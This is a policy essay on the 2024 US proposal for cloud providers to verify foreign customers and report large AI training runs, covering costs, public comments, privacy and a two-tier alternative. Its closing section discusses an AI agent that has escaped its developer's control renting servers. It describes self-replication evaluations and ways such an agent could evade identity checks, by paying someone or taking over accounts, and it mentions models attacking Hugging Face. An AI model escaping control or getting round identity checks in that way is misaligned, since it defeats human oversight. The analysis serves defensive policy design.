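| Timing | Check before the account opens; records available for years | Report before training starts, with updates when plans change |
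| Recipient | The provider, and investigators with legal authority | A government office that understands AI |
| Consequence | Refusal, closure of the account, prosecution | None for an honest report; penalties for silence or lies |
| Exemptions | Providers that prevent abuse in other ways | None for providers that rent out large clusters |

Some of these differences are easy to manage. A provider can keep log-in records for investigators and send training reports to a different office. The two purposes are much harder to reconcile on account size, the customer's nationality and what happens to the customer afterwards.

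### Every small account or a few huge ones

An attacker can do a lot of damage from a server that costs $10 a month, so a deterrence rule has to cover small accounts at small providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered exempting small providers from the 2024 proposal but decided against it because malicious actors could use even a small provider to attack the wider network.

A rule meant to reveal frontier training can leave out nearly all of these firms, because a hosting company with 200 chips can't supply a frontier training run. The department expected its domestic reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, whereas its high estimate of the cloud proposal's cost implied about 1.8 million identity checks a year.

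The number of customers also limits how thorough each check can be. A provider can take weeks to investigate a company that wants to spend $140 million on a training run, and the company will expect that. Someone who wants a $10 server will go elsewhere if the check takes more than a few minutes. Adding a threshold to a single duty can't solve this, because any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers will also exempt most attackers.

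### Foreigners or everyone

Apart from the limits of the emergency statute, there is a practical reason to focus on foreigners if the purpose is to deter misuse, but not if it is to reveal frontier AI training. If a criminal in Ohio rents a server for an attack, American police can search his house and arrest him. If he lives abroad, the provider's records may be the best evidence they can get.

A rule about identifying foreign customers would also burden Americans. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain-name companies, argued that providers would in effect have to verify everybody. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy group, pointed out that few documents prove that somebody is a citizen or permanent resident, and that a driver's license does not, because foreign visitors can get one. The group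 expected providers to keep copies of passports in case of an audit, which could endanger journalists and dissidents.

This objection is somewhat overstated, because the draft also counts anyone located in the United States as a US person. A provider could accept good evidence of location instead of proof of citizenship. But an internet address or a telephone number is weak evidence of location, so a cautious provider might ask for a passport anyway.

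If a visibility rule covered every customer above a high threshold, nobody would have to prove their nationality. The government would need a different legal basis to cover Americans, but it could tell allies that it was treating their companies like its own. Many commenters wanted narrower coverage instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and ten other trade associations, including one from Japan and one representing German industry, asked the department to consider limiting training reports to "countries of concern" (CCIA, 2024). That would please allies, but the department would no longer hear about Aurvik. The duty would then reveal training only in countries that already face American export controls, so it would serve denial better than visibility.

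### Excluding a customer or keeping its cooperation

Once a provider has good evidence that a customer is attacking people, it should normally save the records and close the account. The customer has probably lied from the start and is unlikely to become more truthful.

Training reports depend on the customer's cooperation. The trade associations point out in their letter that providers "do not readily have access" to information such as a customer's training practices or cybersecurity. The government would therefore need Aurvik to answer truthfully this year, and again next year when it trains a larger model. If Aurvik sees another honest developer lose its account after filing a report, it has a reason to understate its plans, split its training run among providers or rent computing power in a country without such a duty.

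A report would be of little use if the government promised never to act on it. A reasonable compromise is to attach no consequences to filing, heavily punish failure to report and false statements, and require separate evidence of danger before anyone restricts a training run. The 2024 proposal partly did this, since a training report alone gave the department no power to stop a run. But the same department would also have decided which foreigners to ban, so a foreign developer might reasonably have doubted that its answers would stay separate from those decisions.

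### The department's estimate of the cost

The cost tables in the Federal Register (2024) put the total cost for all affected firms at about $277,000 to $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs, such as reading the rule, spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. At 3 percent, the range is about $271,000 to $170.9 million. The table lists the yearly costs at 7 percent and the duty each belongs to.

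| Task | Low estimate | High estimate | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 | Both |
| Writing a customer identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 | Identity checks |
| Carrying out the program | $77,880 | $71,532,780 | Identity checks |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 | Identity checks |
| Yearly certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 | Mostly identity checks |
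| Teaching foreign resellers about the program | $13,082 | $2,883,744 | Identity checks |
| Processing resellers' paperwork and training reports | $25,525 | $15,155,250 | Both |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 | |

The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many firms and accounts the rule would cover. The low estimate assumes that 20 of 25 firms would have to set up new programs, each with 100 new accounts to check a year. The high estimate assumes that all 1,837 firms would check 1,000 accounts each. Both put the cost of one check at about $39, for 20 minutes of an operations manager's time.

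The low estimate is hard to believe. The department itself says that four large providers dominate the market, and each surely opens far more than 100 foreign accounts a year. A provider that opened a million would spend $39 million on checks alone. The estimates also cover only managers' and lawyers' time, not software, and only new accounts, though existing foreign customers would need checks too. The high estimate, however, probably includes far too many resellers.

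The five tasks that belong wholly or mostly to identity checks make up roughly 90 percent of the total in both estimates. The line that combines training reports with the resellers' paperwork makes up about 9 percent. The department expected a training report to take 20 minutes on average, which seems far too little for such a detailed document. But even if each report took 100 hours of a lawyer's time at the department's rate of $157 an hour, 15 reports a year would cost only about $236,000.

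The department estimated that reviewing notifications would cost it $409,200 a year, roughly the pay of two full-time employees. But it also assumed 500 notifications, each taking two employees ten hours each at $102.30 an hour, which would cost $1,023,000. It did not estimate the rule's benefits in dollars because it lacked the data.

### Burden and lost customers

The public filed 522 comments by the April 2024 deadline, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many of the detailed objections came from companies that would have had to pay for the checks.

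The Internet Infrastructure Coalition rejected the estimate of $39 per check, citing a survey in which banks reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. At $500 per check, the department's high estimate for carrying out the program would rise from $71.5 million to about $918 million a year. Bank reviews are probably a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who wants a small web server, but a better one for a company that wants thousands of AI chips.

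The coalition made a stronger argument about which firms the rule would cover. The preamble counted content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages near their readers, and proxy services as IaaS, even though customers generally don't run their own software on these services. The coalition wrote that, on a broad reading, people might have to identify themselves to start a blog, and the rule could require "a license to use the Internet". The census category that it considered the best match contains more than 17,000 firms. The department could have avoided much of this burden with a clearer definition, without weakening either purpose.

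The companies also expected to lose foreign customers. Amazon Web Services warned that the rule could undermine national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). In their letter, the trade associations predict a loss of trust in American providers but do not estimate how many customers would leave.

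Identity checks would inconvenience far more customers than training reports would, and someone who needs an ordinary server can easily find one in another country. Training reports would affect only a few customers, but losing one could be expensive. If Aurvik took its $50 million contract elsewhere, its provider would lose about 180 times the department's low estimate of the yearly cost for the whole industry. Training reports would therefore probably cost providers far more in lost business than in paperwork. How many developers would leave depends partly on whether they could find enough chips elsewhere and whether other countries required similar reports.

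### Privacy and government access to records

The two duties raise quite different privacy objections. The Center for Democracy & Technology said training reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when companies may give customer records to the government. According to the group, the act covers most cloud providers because they offer storage or processing to the public. The government needs at least a subpoena to make them disclose a customer's name, address and means of payment, and perhaps a court order for the log of internet addresses. The proposal would have required providers to send all of this to the department without a subpoena or court order, which the group said would "compel violations of the Stored Communications Act".

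This was a serious problem for the 2024 draft, because a provider might have had to break one law to obey another. The act has an exception for customers who consent. The Center for Democracy & Technology said the exception did not apply, but a provider could write consent into the contracts of its few largest customers. Because a court might not accept consent that the government had in effect demanded, it would be safer for the developer to file the report itself, as the act restricts what providers disclose. A provider could make filing a condition of renting a large cluster.

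Identity checks do not raise the same legal problem, as the group acknowledged, because the provider keeps the records until investigators obtain them lawfully. But they affect the privacy of many more people. The two-year retention period would apply to every foreign customer, suspected of wrongdoing or not. The group warned that these files would be an "attractive target" for the kind of hackers the rule was meant to stop.

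It also thought that keeping the files would conflict with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. The Bureau of Industry and Security had addressed European data law only briefly in the preamble, though companies could face European fines. It said that the details it required were either unprotected or covered by exemptions. The trade associations also worried about the agreement that lets companies transfer personal data from the EU to the United States. They thought European customers might suspect American providers of collecting identity documents for the police.

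### Calls for a narrower, later or different rule

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked the department to withdraw the proposal. The trade associations asked it to "split the rule in two" and consider the training reports separately. Instead of routine identity checks, they wanted more emphasis on the exemption for providers that deter abuse by other means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) also saw promise in the exemption, if the department set minimum requirements for a program and gave providers a fair process before revoking an exemption. The coalition doubted that the exemption would save much work, because providers have to collect identity documents to watch for suspicious ones.

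BSA, a software industry group, suggested requiring training reports only when a foreign customer uses "a very large, and defined, amount of training compute", such as 10^26 FLOP. This threshold would suit the goal of revealing frontier training well, and providers would not have had to guess which models could help a hacker.

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks, unlike most of the industry. They thought the department had explained clearly how foreign attackers exploit lax registration. On training reports, they wrote that the proposal "does not explain this objective or the underlying threat model". A criminal can misuse an existing model without training one, so they wanted the department to explain why it meant to monitor training and not the use of finished models. They also wanted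 it to name any dangers other than cyber attacks that it was worried about.

They recommended starting with identity checks and adding training reports only after allies had agreed to similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, developers might move to foreign providers, and allied governments might object to sharing their companies' plans with the US government. Their criticism of the department's reasoning is convincing, but their approach would delay visibility into frontier training until other governments agreed. The EU has since required developers of large models to notify the European Commission, so an American reporting rule would be less unusual now than in 2024.

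### A duty with two tiers

A two-tier rule could combine the trade associations' preference for abuse monitoring with BSA's compute threshold. The lower tier would apply to every account, whatever the customer's nationality. Before opening an account, the provider would confirm that the customer's telephone number and means of payment work. It would then monitor the account for abuse and keep payment and log-in records for a limited time, but it would not ask for a passport.

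Suppose the upper tier begins when a customer has used or booked enough computing power for 10^25 operations within 90 days. This takes about 3,200 H100s and costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. The provider would then use documents to verify who the customer and its owners are, ask where the money comes from and get a signed statement of what the machines are for. The developer would have to report any training run above 10^25 operations to the government before starting it, including any part done on other machines. The provider would compare the report with its billing records.

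The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so a developer would have to split a run of 10^26 operations among more than ten providers to stay under it. If 200 customers a year crossed it and each full check cost $4,500, the highest figure in the bank survey, the checks would cost $900,000 a year. The lower tier should also be fairly cheap, because it adds little to what providers normally ask for. Congress would probably have to pass a law to cover American customers in both tiers.

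### Four customers

A ransomware group, which encrypts its victims' files and demands money to unlock them, rents twenty servers for $10 a month each. That keeps it in the lower tier, where it needs only a working telephone number and a means of payment, and it can buy both. If the group uses one account, the provider can shut down all twenty servers when it discovers the first attack. If it opens twenty accounts, it has to pass the check twenty times. The 2024 proposal would have required a verified identity as well, so the two-tier design is slightly easier for this group to get past. The loss of deterrence is probably small, since an organised gang can afford a false identity.

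Aurvik, the foreign start-up that openly trains a frontier model, crosses the threshold as soon as it signs its contract. The provider checks its owners, and Aurvik files a report before training starts, rather than the provider filing one up to six days afterwards. Barlow Labs would have to do the same in Texas. Aurvik already has to notify the European Commission if it wants to sell its model in Europe, so an American report that accepted the same information would add little work. Aurvik could still avoid the American report by renting from a provider's Irish subsidiary, unless the rule covered subsidiaries or Ireland had a similar rule. Feldgoise and Dohmen's advice to work with allies therefore applies to the two-tier design as much as to the original proposal.

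The third customer is Calder Ridge Analytics, an invented Delaware company that a foreign intelligence service secretly funds. Its American director owns all the shares on paper and has a real passport. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would probably conclude that the company and its only owner were American, so the rule would not cover the account. With two tiers, nationality would not exempt Calder Ridge. If it asked for 4,000 chips, the provider would have to find out how a company with no sales could pay $17 million for three months of use.

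A careful intelligence service could invent investors and revenue, and the check might miss the deception. But the director would have to sign a statement about what the machines are for, and he lives where American police can arrest him for lying. This requirement makes him harder to recruit and gives investigators someone to question later. If Calder Ridge rents only fifty ordinary servers for hacking, it stays in the lower tier, where the provider would have to catch it by noticing the attacks.

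The last customer is an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. If Aurvik tells an agent to rent a server, the account belongs to Aurvik, and the provider can check Aurvik as usual. But if an agent has escaped its developer's control and rents a server for itself, there may be no person behind the account to check. The 2024 draft defined a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with the provider, so its drafters evidently assumed that a person would be behind every account.

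The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on the skills they would need to copy themselves onto other machines, such as obtaining money and computing power. In its April 2025 results, leading models could often rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute reported much higher success rates than two years earlier, with models doing best at the early steps, such as getting access to computing power. These simplified tests in controlled settings do not show that a model could survive on its own in the real world, but newer models may well be better at passing identity checks.

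The two-tier design is weak in this case because the lower tier would not require an identity document, which is one of the few things an escaped agent does not have. If a copy of the model needed a server with eight AI chips, renting that server would cost about $11,500 a month at $2 per chip-hour. Four hundred such servers would fit below the upper threshold.

The government could add a third tier in between, with a live identity check for anyone who rents a server powerful enough to run a leading model. The check would apply to universities and small AI companies, but not to people with ordinary websites. An AI agent might still pay somebody to pass the check or take over an existing account. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they broke in rather than opening an account. Providers would therefore also have to watch for accounts that suddenly start renting AI chips,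 and phone the owners to ask whether a person placed the order.
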